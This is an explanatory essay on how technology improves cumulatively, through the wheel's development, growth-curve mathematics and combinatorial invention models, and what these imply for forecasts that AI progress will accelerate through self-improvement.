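# Cumulative technological improvement and what it implies for the pace of AI progress

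## What it means for technology to improve faster

Technology improves cumulatively when each design keeps and builds on the gains of earlier ones. People have long made tools this way, but new machines have appeared far more quickly in the past two and a half centuries than in the millennia before. Some writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to speed this up further. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) argues that intelligence is the main driver of innovation, so if machines also supply it, change that now takes decades might take a year or less. Whether history supports that expectation depends a good deal on what "faster" means. Transport is a convenient first example because its milestones have dates.

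| Advance | Date | Time since the advance above |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | about 3900–3600 BC | |
| Spoked wheel | about 2000–1800 BC | 1,600–2,100 years |
| Steam carriage | 1769 | about 3,600–3,800 years |
| Steam locomotive on rails | 1804 | 35 years |
| Motor car | 1886 | 82 years |
| Aeroplane | 1903 | 17 years |
| Jet aircraft | 1939 | 36 years |
| Spaceflight (Moon landing) | 1969 | 30 years |

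The two oldest dates are the least certain. *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* (Alacoque, Bulliet and James, 2024) supports the theory that copper miners in the Carpathian Mountains had wheels as early as 3900 BC. The earliest known depictions are clay mugs shaped like four-wheeled wagons, from a culture that formed no later than 3600 BC. For the spoked wheel, *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes* (Librado, Khan and colleagues, 2021) points to chariots that the Sintashta people, who lived beyond the Urals, buried with their horses.

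From 1769 the dates are firmer. In that year the French military engineer Nicolas Cugnot built the first vehicle that moved without animal power, according to Mathias's *Fardier* (Musée des arts et métiers, Paris). Protheroe-Jones's *Birth of the Railway Locomotive* (2020) recounts that Richard Trevithick's locomotive pulled ten tons of iron and 70 passengers along a Welsh tramroad on 21 February 1804. Mercedes-Benz's *The original "Benz Patent Motor Car", 1886* dates the birth of the car to Carl Benz's patent application of January 1886. The Wright brothers' first powered flight lasted 12 seconds and followed four years of work and three full-sized gliders, according to the National Air and Space Museum's *1903 Wright Flyer*. The jet is the German Heinkel He 178, which first flew in August 1939, and the Moon landing came 66 years after the Wrights' first flight. Anyone who draws up such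 a list picks the entries with hindsight, and replacing the Moon landing with Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit would cut the last gap from 30 years to 22.

The gaps shrink from millennia to decades, but not steadily. They alternately lengthen and shorten down the column, and almost all of the shrinkage happens in one step after 1769, when the gap drops about a hundredfold. The five gaps since then (35, 82, 17, 36 and 30 years) show only a weak downward trend.

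### Three claims in one table

The dates in this table bear directly only on whether milestones come closer together. They are easily read as also showing that a given technology improves at a rising rate, or that newer technologies improve faster than older ones, but the table has no information about how good any of the machines were or how quickly they improved once they existed.

To judge whether a technology is improving at a rising rate, one has to follow a single measure of it over time. Trevithick reported that his engine went nearly five miles an hour, and Museum Wales' *Richard Trevithick’s steam locomotive* adds that a century later trains regularly reached sixty. That is a twelvefold gain in just under a hundred years. The usual way to express such a gain is the doubling time. Twelvefold is about 3.6 doublings, so if the growth was steady, train speed doubled roughly every 27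 years. Some researchers prefer the time constant, the time a measure of quality takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). It is 1.44 times the doubling time, or about 39 years for the trains. But two readings a century apart cannot show whether the growth was steady, because speed could have doubled quickly at first and slowly later, or the reverse, with the same average.

We can judge whether newer technologies improve faster than older ones by comparing their doubling times. AI's is short. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, track algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. By one simple measure, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about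 every nine months. The comparison with trains is rough because there is no clear way to equate an increase in speed with a halving of the computation needed for training.

One of the three claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that train speed doubled every 27 years and algorithmic efficiency every nine months, and that these doubling times stayed fixed. The newer technology would improve much faster than the older one, but neither technology's rate of improvement would rise. Milestones could also come closer together just because more people were inventing more kinds of things, even if no single device was improving at a rising rate. A forecast that AI progress will accelerate is a claim about one technology, or one family of technologies, so a list of vehicles with shrinking gaps between them does not establish it.

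### Growth curves and the scale of the axis

The meaning of "rising rate" also depends on the kind of growth. Here are three series that all start at 10.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Exponential | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Hyperbolic | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

Linear growth adds the same amount at every step, here 10. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at every step, here 2, so its doubling time is constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps getting shorter, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbolic series in the table follows 60 ÷ (6 − step). It takes three steps to go from 10 to 20, one and a half to reach 40, and three quarters of a step to reach 80. The intervals keep halving and add up to six steps, at which point the formula divides by zero. No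 physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic curve can at best describe a limited period of history, and growth has to depart from the curve before that point.

For most of its run, the hyperbolic series is the lowest of the three. It catches up with the linear series only at step 5 and passes the exponential one at about step 5.9. A few early readings are therefore poor evidence of which kind of growth is under way.

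On an ordinary chart with a linear scale, exponential growth looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden take-off, even though the quantity grows by the same factor at every step. If a chart 20 centimetres high shows twenty doublings, the quantity grows from 1 to about a million. After ten doublings it has reached 1,024, which is only a fifth of a millimetre above the axis. The last three doublings take up seven eighths of the height. If the chart is redrawn with ten more doublings, the old take-off disappears into the flat part and a new one appears further to the right, because its position depends on where the chart ends and not on any event in the growth itself.

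A logarithmic scale removes the illusion. Equal distances on it represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Each doubling raises the line by the same amount (one centimetre on the chart above), so exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Linear growth flattens, while hyperbolic growth still curves upwards. If a quantity curves upwards on a logarithmic scale, it is growing faster than exponentially.

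The Roots of Progress' *Why was progress so slow in the past?* applies the test to world economic output over the very long run. Both total output and output per person curve upwards on the logarithmic scale, which means their growth rates have risen. This doesn't show that individual technologies are improving faster, because an economy can speed up by adding new industries while each existing technology improves at an unchanged pace.

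Timelines of inventions have no misleading vertical scale, only dates, but their entries crowd together at the recent end. Our World in Data starts its history of technology with stone tools 3.4 million years ago, and the control of fire comes 2.4 million years later. On a straight line one metre long, everything since farming began about 12,000 years ago would fit into the last three and a half millimetres, and everything since 1800 into less than a tenth of a millimetre. To make the chart legible, Our World in Data wound the early part into a spiral, with 200,000 years to each turn, and stretched the timeline again from 1800. Whatever one thinks of the choice of entries, the crowding comes from their dates.

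### Stock, additions and use

Two people can disagree about whether a technology is improving faster, even when they use the same measure, because one is looking at how much it gains each year and the other at its growth rate. Economists often write the level a technology has reached (the stock) as A and the yearly gain as Ȧ ("A-dot"), so the growth rate is Ȧ/A. If a technology at 100 gains 10 in one year and 10.5 in the next, the yearly gain has risen, but the growth rate has fallen from 10 per cent to about 9.5. In the economic work on AI, "acceleration" normally means a rising growth rate, which is a more demanding standard than a rising yearly gain.

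Inventing a technology is also different from using it widely. Trevithick's locomotive was too heavy for its brittle cast-iron track, and within a few months its owners had turned it into a stationary engine. He designed two more, in 1805 and 1808, but found no backers. Other engineers had viable engines hauling coal in the 1810s, and the first long-distance steam railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By Protheroe-Jones's count, steam locomotives took 25 years to go from experimental to reliable, and it took a few more decades before steam railways ran on every continent. The car, which Benz patented in 1886, spread faster. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *The birth of the motor car*, it was a common sight on European roads by the end of the 19th century.

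Dating the table by use would remove Cugnot's carriage, which he gave up in 1771. The locomotive would move to about 1830 and the car to about 1900, shrinking the gap between them from 82 years to 70. The Roots of Progress describes a longer delay for the threshing machine, which separates grain from straw. People were discussing such machines by the 1600s and a few mechanics could build one by the 1700s, but farmers didn't widely adopt them until around the middle of the 1800s, when railways could deliver them. The essay points out that a machine that stays on its inventor's farm has no effect on the economy.

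Something similar could happen with AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not.

### How strongly progress feeds back

The usual explanation for a technology improving faster without anyone putting more into it is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Trevithick's locomotive was part of a small one. The ironworks that built it also supplied the iron it hauled, and cheaper haulage makes the iron for the next engine a little cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably have some feedback. The presence of a loop is therefore weak evidence that a technology will speed up, and the argument depends on how strong the loop is.

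Economists use an elasticity to measure how strongly an input affects an output. It is the percentage change in the output caused by a one per cent change in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. The elasticity of Y with respect to X is (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y). If Y = Xᵃ, the elasticity is a. With a = 0.5, one per cent more input yields about half a per cent more output, and doubling the output takes four times the input.

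When a technology feeds back into its own progress, the relevant elasticity is that of the additions, Ȧ, with respect to the stock, A. Suppose a technology grows by 10 per cent a year at level 1 and then reaches level 4 with the same researchers and equipment.

- With an elasticity of 0.5, the yearly additions double while the stock quadruples, and the growth rate falls to 5 per cent.
- With an elasticity of 1, the additions quadruple as well, and growth stays at 10 per cent.
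- With an elasticity of 1.5, the additions rise eightfold and growth goes up to 20 per cent.

The three series in the earlier table correspond to elasticities of 0 (linear), 1 (exponential) and 2 (hyperbolic). If the elasticity stays above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

Cunningham and colleagues call growth above the line self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate climbs while outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing hardware, stay fixed. The definition holds these inputs fixed because a technology can also improve faster when firms keep hiring more people to work on it, but that speed-up lasts only as long as the hiring does. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the measured elasticity is well below 1, so steady growth there has required ever more research effort.

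AI may differ because it adds a second loop, in which better algorithms make more capable models, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If one per cent more algorithmic efficiency raised capability by 0.5 per cent, and one per cent more capability raised research output by 0.6 per cent, the loop would contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Progress accelerates by itself only if this contribution, plus any direct effect of the stock of algorithms on further discoveries, exceeds 1. I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, assumed that the loop would be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the loop.

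They also estimate how close AI progress is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' scores on many tests, and calculate that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents came out. They describe this as a rough calculation with vast uncertainty in both the data and the model. They think the gain has been rising lately and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

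## How the wheel and axle developed by small improvements

A technology can improve a great deal with hardly any feedback, as long as people keep what worked last time and change a little of it. Researchers who study culture call this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* lists it among the traits thought to set humans apart from chimpanzees and orangutans, which also have cultures. The wheel is a good test of how much the ratchet effect can improve a technology, because its physics is simple enough to quantify each change.

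### From rollers to free-turning wheels

Alacoque and colleagues, who favour the view that copper miners in the Carpathians invented the wheel, propose that it developed from log rollers in three steps. Logs laid under a load let it move with almost no sliding, but each log drops out behind the load and someone has to carry it round to the front. A mine passage barely wider than the load leaves no room to do this. The logs also drift out of line.

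On this account, the miners first cut sockets into the underside of the ore container so that the rollers travelled with it, which solved both problems. The container could also fill the full width of the passage, which meant fewer trips and less digging. The rollers now rubbed against their sockets as they turned, which added friction. This was still better than dragging the container on runners, because the rubbing was between two wooden surfaces that the miners could smooth and grease, rather than against the ground, which they could do little about. Grooves around the rollers, where they sat in the sockets, kept the grease from wiping off on the ground.

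Next, the grooves widened and merged until the roller had become a slender axle with a disc at each end. This one-piece design is called a wheelset. The first motive may have been to clear stones, but a wheelset is also lighter than a roller and much easier to push. It corners badly because both wheels have to turn at the same rate. On a bend the outer wheel has further to go, so one of them drags. This hardly mattered in a mine, because miners could dig their passages straight.

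About 500 years later, wheels began to turn independently of the axle. Carts could turn corners, and the joint between wheel and axle took less strain because the wheel no longer twisted the axle. In a computer simulation of spruce parts, a failure index (on which 1 means breakage) peaked at 0.56 for the wheelset's axle and 0.43 for the axle with separate wheels. Alacoque and colleagues list no drawback to this last step, but the design is harder to build because the maker has to fit each wheel loosely enough to turn and tightly enough not to wobble.

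### Why a thin axle helps

When a wheel of radius R turns once, the cart moves forward 2πR, but an axle of radius r slides only 2πr against its socket. Friction acts over a shorter distance than the push does, so the push can be smaller in roughly the same proportion. By balancing the forces on a cart that rolls at a steady speed, Alacoque and colleagues arrive at

P = m g μ ρ / √(1 + μ²(1 − ρ²))

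Here P is the pushing force in newtons, m is the mass of the cart and its load without the wheels, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The coefficient of friction, μ, is the friction between axle and socket divided by the force pressing them together, and ρ is the axle radius divided by the wheel radius. The square root accounts for the slight angle at which the axle presses on its socket, and changes P by at most about 4 per cent when μ is 0.3.

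For a plain roller in a socket, ρ is 1 and the force reduces to μmg. Dragging the same load over a surface with the same friction takes the same force, so the sockets alone saved effort only if they were smoother or better greased than the ground. The table gives the force for a 200 kg load, and its last column shows the force if grease halves the friction.

| Axle radius ÷ wheel radius | Force at μ = 0.3 | Force at μ = 0.15 |
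|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain roller) | 589 N | 294 N |
| 0.5 | 285 N | 146 N |
| 0.2 | 113 N | 58 N |
| 0.1 | 56 N | 29 N |

A push of 589 newtons equals the weight of a 60 kg person, while 56 newtons is the weight of a bag of less than 6 kg. The thin axle cuts the force about tenfold and the grease halves it again, so together they cut it about twentyfold. Whoever found a better grease got the full benefit of the thin axle without having to reinvent it.

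The formula treats the wheel as touching a firm surface at a point, so it leaves out losses in the ground. Mud and ruts would add to every figure in the table.

### What the design algorithm found

Alacoque and colleagues also wrote a program to search for the wheel. They started it with a solid wooden roller under a cart, gave it a fixed amount of material with the properties of spruce, and allowed only shapes that a lathe could turn. The program had no description of a wheel. It minimised the sum of the pushing force and a measure of how much the part gave way under load. The second term was needed because, by the force formula alone, the best axle would have no thickness.

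The search ran for 776 rounds of small changes and took nearly ten hours on a computing cluster. Two grooves appeared in the roller and deepened, then the middle narrowed into an axle while the ends spread into discs. The search therefore found at least one way to get from a roller to a wheelset through small changes alone.

The program's result doesn't show that anyone took that route. The researchers began with the known wheel and looked for a starting shape, a goal and a set of constraints that would lead to it, so the program's success is less surprising than it looks. The program could also calculate at each round which small changes would lower its score, which a miner with an axe could not do. It covers only the middle step of the three, because it starts with rollers that are already captive and shapes a single piece of wood, so it can never separate a wheel from its axle. The other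 two steps look more like distinct inventions, and the paper describes a slow evolution broken up by discrete innovations. There is no direct evidence of rollers in the Carpathians, although the historical record shows them in places as far apart as Assyria and Fiji, and modern experimenters have moved megaliths on them. The paper claims only a "plausible" line of descent, which seems about right.

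### The dispute over where the wheel began

Chandler (2017), in *Why Reinvent the Wheel?*, put the mining theory to its author, the historian Richard Bulliet, and three other scholars. The anthropologist David Anthony knew of no tunnel mines where an ore cart would make sense until the late Bronze Age, more than two thousand years after the first wheels. He said earlier miners dug open pits and trenches on steep, uneven ground. Bulliet agreed that miners dug trenches but thought a small cart could run in one a metre wide, where a team of oxen could not. The archaeologist Daniel Potts objected that metal objects from the region's graves are few and small in this period, which suggests people were using less copper than before. Bulliet answered that people often look for better methods just when the old ones are failing, citing Newcomen's engine, which pumped water out of English mines.

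The order of the designs is also in doubt. A wheel from the Ljubljana Marshes in Slovenia, which Alacoque and colleagues call the oldest known transport wheel, is between 5,100 and 5,350 years old and has the square hole of a wheelset. But Anthony pointed to wooden wheels from the steppes, dated to about 3000 BC, with round holes that let them turn freely, and to clay models whose holes also seem to be round. He concluded that people used both kinds at the same time. If so, the 500-year delay before independent wheels, a figure from Bulliet's book, may never have happened. Bulliet has also changed his mind about log rollers. In 2017 he held that the wheel had nothing to do with them, but in 2024 he co-wrote the paper that derives it from them.

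The evidence for wheels in Mesopotamia is three or four centuries younger than the evidence in Europe. Anthony still thought it premature to rule out Mesopotamia as the place of invention, since one more find in a bog could move the oldest date somewhere else. The physics of the wheelset is the same wherever it was invented, but the explanation that mine passages favoured it depends on the location.

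### Wheels that led to no vehicles

Discs that spin on a stick may be much older than carts. In *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies*, Yashuv and Grosman (2024) examined 113 pierced pebbles from a village near the Sea of Galilee and interpreted them as spindle whorls, small weights that keep a stick spinning while it twists fibre into thread. The pebbles weigh 9 grams on average, and in all but one of the finished ones the hole is at or near the centre of mass. Four unfinished pebbles have off-centre drill marks, which may be why their makers threw them away. The measurements fit whorls better than beads, fishing weights, loom weights or mace heads. A craft expert who tried replicas had trouble spinning wool but spun flax at a pace she was happy with. The researchers did not look for wear from use, so the test shows only that the stones could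 have worked as whorls.

Yashuv and Grosman see these stones as an early form of the wheel and axle. The resemblance is real, but a whorl grips its stick, spins with it and carries no load, while a cart axle has to turn under a heavy load as the cart above it stays level. About six thousand years separate the pebbles from the earliest date proposed for wheeled transport, and whorls are scarce in the region for much of that time. Spinners may have switched to materials that rot (some peoples have used roots, and even a small green potato), in which case the knowledge survived without leaving a trace. Or people may have lost the knowledge and rediscovered it, since improvements accumulate only while somebody keeps passing the technique on.

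Excavators have found toy animals on wheels at several pre-Columbian sites in the Americas, but no evidence that anyone there used wheels for transport. The usual explanation is that the Americas had no large animals to pull a cart. Bulliet told Chandler that this is not enough, because people in Japan and the Sahel hauled wheeled loads by hand, and Native North Americans did not take up wagons even after they had horses. Anthony defended the link between wheels and animals, arguing that llamas and dogs carry packs well and that people used the animal power they had in the way that suited their economies.

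Even where wheels carried loads, neighbours could ignore them for a long time. Bulliet noted that Mesopotamia had wheeled transport from 3000 BC, but Egypt, though in regular contact with it, did without until about 1600 BC, when it adopted the war chariot. He also thought that Europeans made only limited use of carts between the fall of Rome and the 17th century. That probably goes too far, as Anthony pointed to medieval pictures of hay wagons. The scholars agreed that wheels are inefficient where roads are poor or missing, and roads are expensive to build and maintain. So besides knowing how to make a wheel, people needed firm ground, a load worth moving and no pack animal that could do the job more cheaply. A copper mine with straight passages and heavy ore would have met all these conditions, which is the best argument for looking there.

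### Wheel chains in the laboratory

Archaeological evidence cannot show whether the people who improved the wheel understood why their changes worked. In 2019 a team in Lille published an experiment on that question. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by one of the researchers who later challenged the result, describes the set-up. A wheel with four spokes rolls down a one-metre track, and each spoke carries a weight that can slide towards or away from the hub. Participants work in chains of five, and each has five attempts to make the wheel faster. The next person in the chain sees the last two arrangements and their speeds.

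The wheel's speed depends on two properties. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and a centre of mass that starts high gives it a better initial push. Moving a weight outwards to raise the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best design is a compromise. Each of the four weights has 12 possible positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements, far too many to try one by one.

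In Lille, the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to 146 for the fifth, which cut the descent time from roughly 29 seconds to 25. The chains closed about 70% of the gap to the fastest possible wheel. After their attempts, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which would win. Their scores stayed flat, at 4.6 out of ten for the first person and 4.5 for the fifth. In half of the 28 chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels did not improve any faster. Most theories covered one of the two properties or neither, and people who inherited a theory about one property learned less about the other.

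Researchers in Lyon challenged the Lille result. The Lille test had offered three answers for each pair (first wheel, second wheel, no difference), and "no difference" was always wrong. Participants who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have picked "no difference" about a third of the time and lost those points. The Lyon researchers removed that option, wrote longer tests of 24 questions and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. With these changes, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) report in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, understanding rose along with speed.

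A third run, in Gothenburg, complicates both results. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) tested 90 people in 18 chains. In six chains, an experimenter asked participants to explain their reasoning as they worked, and in another six, people passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Neither change made a clear difference. Wheel speed rose again. It correlated with the quality of participants' written theories, which improved from the first person to the fourth, but not with scores on the prediction test. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants practise building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them.

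That criticism looks sound, and it weakens the original evidence that the Lille participants had learned nothing, but it does not show that understanding made the wheels faster. Later participants inherited both better wheels and other people's theories, so they would have written better theories even if all the progress had come from copying. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) review the wider literature and argue that selective copying of successful solutions is enough for cumulative improvement. All three wheel experiments are consistent with that view, but also with people using whatever understanding they have.

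Understanding probably matters more when conditions change. Many people prepare manioc, a root crop, by steps whose purpose they cannot explain, and the method works as long as circumstances stay the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people need to know why a technique worked in order to adapt it when the usual materials run out or an old tool has to do a new job. The wheel experiments could not test this because the track, the spokes and the goal never changed.

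The experiments are artificial in other ways as well. Participants moved the weights through a computer, and in Gothenburg many did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them. Nobody could add a fifth spoke or replace the axle, so participants were only tuning a design that someone else had invented. Improvement along a chain also does not prove that handing work on works better than letting one person continue. Some critics want a lone learner to get as much time as the whole chain, or 100 minutes for a chain of four people with 25 minutes each. Derex and colleagues reply that this comparison has its own bias, because a chain loses information at every handover while a lone worker keeps everything they can remember, although they may also get bored.

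### Accumulation without acceleration

The ratchet explains how a series of ordinary people can end up with a better wheel than the first of them made, but it gives no reason to expect the improvement to speed up. Everyone in the wheel chains had five attempts, however good the wheel they inherited. A better wheel gave them a head start, but not a reliable one. Högberg and colleagues found that wheel speed tended to dip at the first attempt after a handover, apparently because newcomers tried their own ideas before returning to what they had been given.

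Later participants also had less room for improvement. In all three laboratories, the fourth person in the chain came close to the maximum speed, so the fifth could add little. In the terms of the previous section, the stock grew while the additions to it shrank. A real cart has more room for improvement than a laboratory wheel. With μ at 0.3 and the same 200 kg load, halving the axle's radius from that of the wheel reduces the force by 304 newtons, and halving it again reduces the force by another 144. Each halving cuts the force by about half, so the proportional gain stays about the same until the axle is too thin to carry the load.

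If the proposed dates are right, independent wheels came about 500 years after the wheelset, and spokes came 1,400 to 1,600 years after that. Ball bearings, which brought back rolling in place of sliding at the axle, arrived in 1869, more than 3,600 years after spokes. This short list leaves out many smaller changes, so it does not establish that progress on the wheel slowed down. But these milestones did not come closer together, even though people kept and built on the wheel for nearly six thousand years. The feedback was weak because having a better cart did little to help people design the next one.

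## How existing inventions combine into new ones

Making a new technology by combining existing ones is called recombination. Wheels and axles, for example, could be used in other machines as well as carts. Unlike the ratchet effect, recombination gives a reason to expect invention to speed up, because each new device can also become a part of later ones.

The idea goes back at least to 1922, when the sociologist William Ogburn observed that inventors build new technologies out of existing ones. The economist W. Brian Arthur later built a theory of how technology evolves around it. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, give the example of radio. In 1912 engineers combined the triode, a kind of vacuum tube, with other circuit parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier let them build an oscillator, which generates pure waves, and with both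 devices they could build a mixer, which shifts a signal's frequency. Transmitters, receivers and broadcasting followed.

The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of parts. With 10 parts, each can join any of the other 9, but multiplying 10 by 9 counts every pair twice, so there are 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs.

| Parts | Pairs | Triples | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
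| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | about 1.1 trillion |

Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. If the same share of pairs led to a useful invention every year, yearly additions would also quadruple whenever the stock doubled, an elasticity of about 2, which is enough for hyperbolic growth. The number of larger combinations grows much faster than the number of pairs. But these are only possible combinations, and somebody still has to make the parts work together.

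### The parts of the car and the aeroplane

The bicycle brought together several parts that the first cars used. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) describes how it developed. Riders of the earliest version pushed themselves along with their feet. Makers then attached pedals and cranks to the front wheel. Because the wheel turned only once for each turn of the pedals, they kept enlarging it to gain speed, which made the bicycle dangerously unstable. A chain running between toothed wheels solved the problem by letting a bicycle go fast on wheels of ordinary size.

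Carl Benz's car of 1886 borrowed heavily from the bicycle. It had wire-spoked wheels with solid rubber tyres, a frame of steel tubes, and chains to drive the rear wheels. Bicycles had used ball bearings since 1869. Nikolaus Otto had built a working four-stroke engine, the type Benz used, in 1876. But Otto's engines were heavy stationary machines that ran on piped gas, so Benz had to design a smaller one that ran on petrol. John Dunlop made air-filled tyres for a bicycle in 1888, and carmakers adopted them in the 1890s.

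The aeroplane fits the argument less well. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a combination of gliders and internal combustion engines. Both existed before 1903, and the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle business, used chains and sprockets to drive their propellers. But putting an engine on wings was clearly not enough. Samuel Langley did this in 1903 with an engine about four times as powerful as the Wrights', and his machine fell into the Potomac River on both attempts, the second nine days before the Wrights flew. Its weak structure was probably as much to blame as its poor controls.

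The Wrights found no good existing method for keeping an aircraft balanced, so they had to invent one. Otto Lilienthal, the leading glider pilot of the 1890s, steered by shifting his weight, and he died in a crash in 1896. The Wrights instead twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, and later linked this to a movable rudder. They developed the system on a kite and three gliders before fitting an engine. The published figures for lift did not match how their gliders behaved, so they tested wing shapes in their own wind tunnel. They had to design their own propellers, and since no manufacturer offered a light enough engine, they had one built in their shop.

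If any arrangement of familiar materials counts as recombination, the claim that inventions come from recombination can hardly be wrong and explains little. All this would then qualify, because wires, pulleys and rudders were old too. Derex, following Arthur, says that new technologies are not literally made of old ones. Even if the inventors of the hunting bow knew both the bow drill and the spear, they did not simply join the two. They had to combine what the tools could do, which meant changing each of them. Counting pairs of tools leaves out the time and effort this takes.

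### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that people could make in one step from what already exists. Koppl and colleagues, who include Kauffman, turn the idea into an equation:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + P × [α₁C(Mₜ, 1) + α₂C(Mₜ, 2) + α₃C(Mₜ, 3) + …]

Here Mₜ is the number of kinds of goods at step t, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, so C(10, 2) is 45. P times αᵢ is the chance that a particular set of i goods leads to a useful new one during a step. αᵢ gets smaller as i rises, because combining many goods is harder than combining a few. The first term in the brackets covers changes to a single good, such as a better axe.

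*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) works through a simpler version that leaves out this first term and lets every combination succeed. Two items form one pair, for a total of three items. Three items form three pairs and one triple, for a total of seven. Seven items form 120 combinations, for a total of 127. The next step brings the total to about 10³⁸.

Real inventors fail far more often. If each combination has a 1 per cent chance of success per step, the start is very slow.

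| Items | Combinations of two or more | Steps to add one more item |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 |
| 5 | 26 | 4 |
| 6 | 57 | 2 |
| 7 | 120 | 1 |

The first new item takes 100 of the roughly 140 steps in the table. Each later item arrives at least twice as quickly as the one before, because a new item can replace an old one in anything that was already possible, which at least doubles the options. One unchanging rule therefore produces both the long quiet period and the sudden rise. The table counts only whole items, while the equation also counts fractions of an item as they build up, so its total grows faster. Cortês and colleagues find that it passes ten billion after 85 steps.

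The length of the quiet period depends heavily on the number of items at the start. With a success rate of one in ten thousand, the explosion comes after 7,800 steps when starting from two items, but after only 20 when starting from ten. If large combinations are less likely to succeed, the explosion comes later but still happens. Losing old items prevents it only if enough are lost. In the 1 per cent example, the stock dies out if more than 0.5 per cent of items disappear per step, while a loss of 0.4 per cent only delays the explosion from step 85 to step 167.

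*Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) lets items appear and disappear at random and proves that the stock of items always either explodes or dies out. In one example, which starts with ten items and has no losses, the explosion comes after 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of only 12. Anyone who knows the success rates can therefore predict the date fairly well, but it is much harder to predict from the curve alone. Cortês and colleagues run a version in which people mostly improve single items, and the stock grows exponentially for about 200 steps, then explodes with essentially no warning.

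In versions of the model where time is continuous, the total number of inventions reaches infinity at a finite date. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives such a date and notes that the ageing of old innovations can sometimes prevent the total from reaching infinity.

Koppl and colleagues use their equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people have tinkered in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that a take-off was bound to happen eventually, without a special cause such as English institutions or Calvinism. Rulers who seized inventors' goods would lower P and delay the take-off, but not prevent it. Combined with a standard model of output, the equation roughly reproduces world production from AD 1 to 2015.

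This fit is weak evidence because the researchers chose the parameters to match the curve, and other feedbacks, such as growth in the number of inventors, can produce a similar shape. They also start the model in AD 1 with 50 or 88 kinds of goods, although Steel and colleagues think people had perhaps thousands of different tools 3,000 years earlier. M is therefore better read as an index of technology than as a count of goods.

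The equation also has a less obvious weakness, which is that it gives failed combinations another chance at every step. Suppose instead that each pair gets one trial, with a 1 per cent chance of success. With 40 parts in stock, a new part creates 40 untried pairs and so leads to 0.4 further inventions on average. Each of those leads to about 0.4 more, and invention soon stops. With 200 parts, each new part leads to two more and growth explodes. Under this rule, a society with fewer than about 100 parts would not take off just by waiting. Cortês and colleagues remove the repeats for the case where every combination succeeds, and growth barely slows (the stock goes 2, 3, 6, 59), but they see no simple way to do so for lower success rates. Real invention probably falls between the two rules, because a failed combination can become workable when other technologies improve.

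### Circuits built from circuits

Arthur and Polak tested recombination in a computer simulation whose technologies were logic circuits. The simulation began with a single component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step the program wired together up to 12 existing circuits at random. The program had a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. If a new circuit met a need better than the existing ones, or met it with fewer parts, the program kept it as a building block.

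Within 250,000 steps, various runs produced circuits as complicated as a 4-bit adder, which adds two four-digit binary numbers. A run with a shorter list of needs, chosen to help with addition, produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps, while some runs with the broad list took over 675,000 steps to find even a 4-bit adder. A circuit with as many inputs and outputs as an 8-bit adder could perform any of more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ functions, so random search would almost certainly not have found the adder directly.

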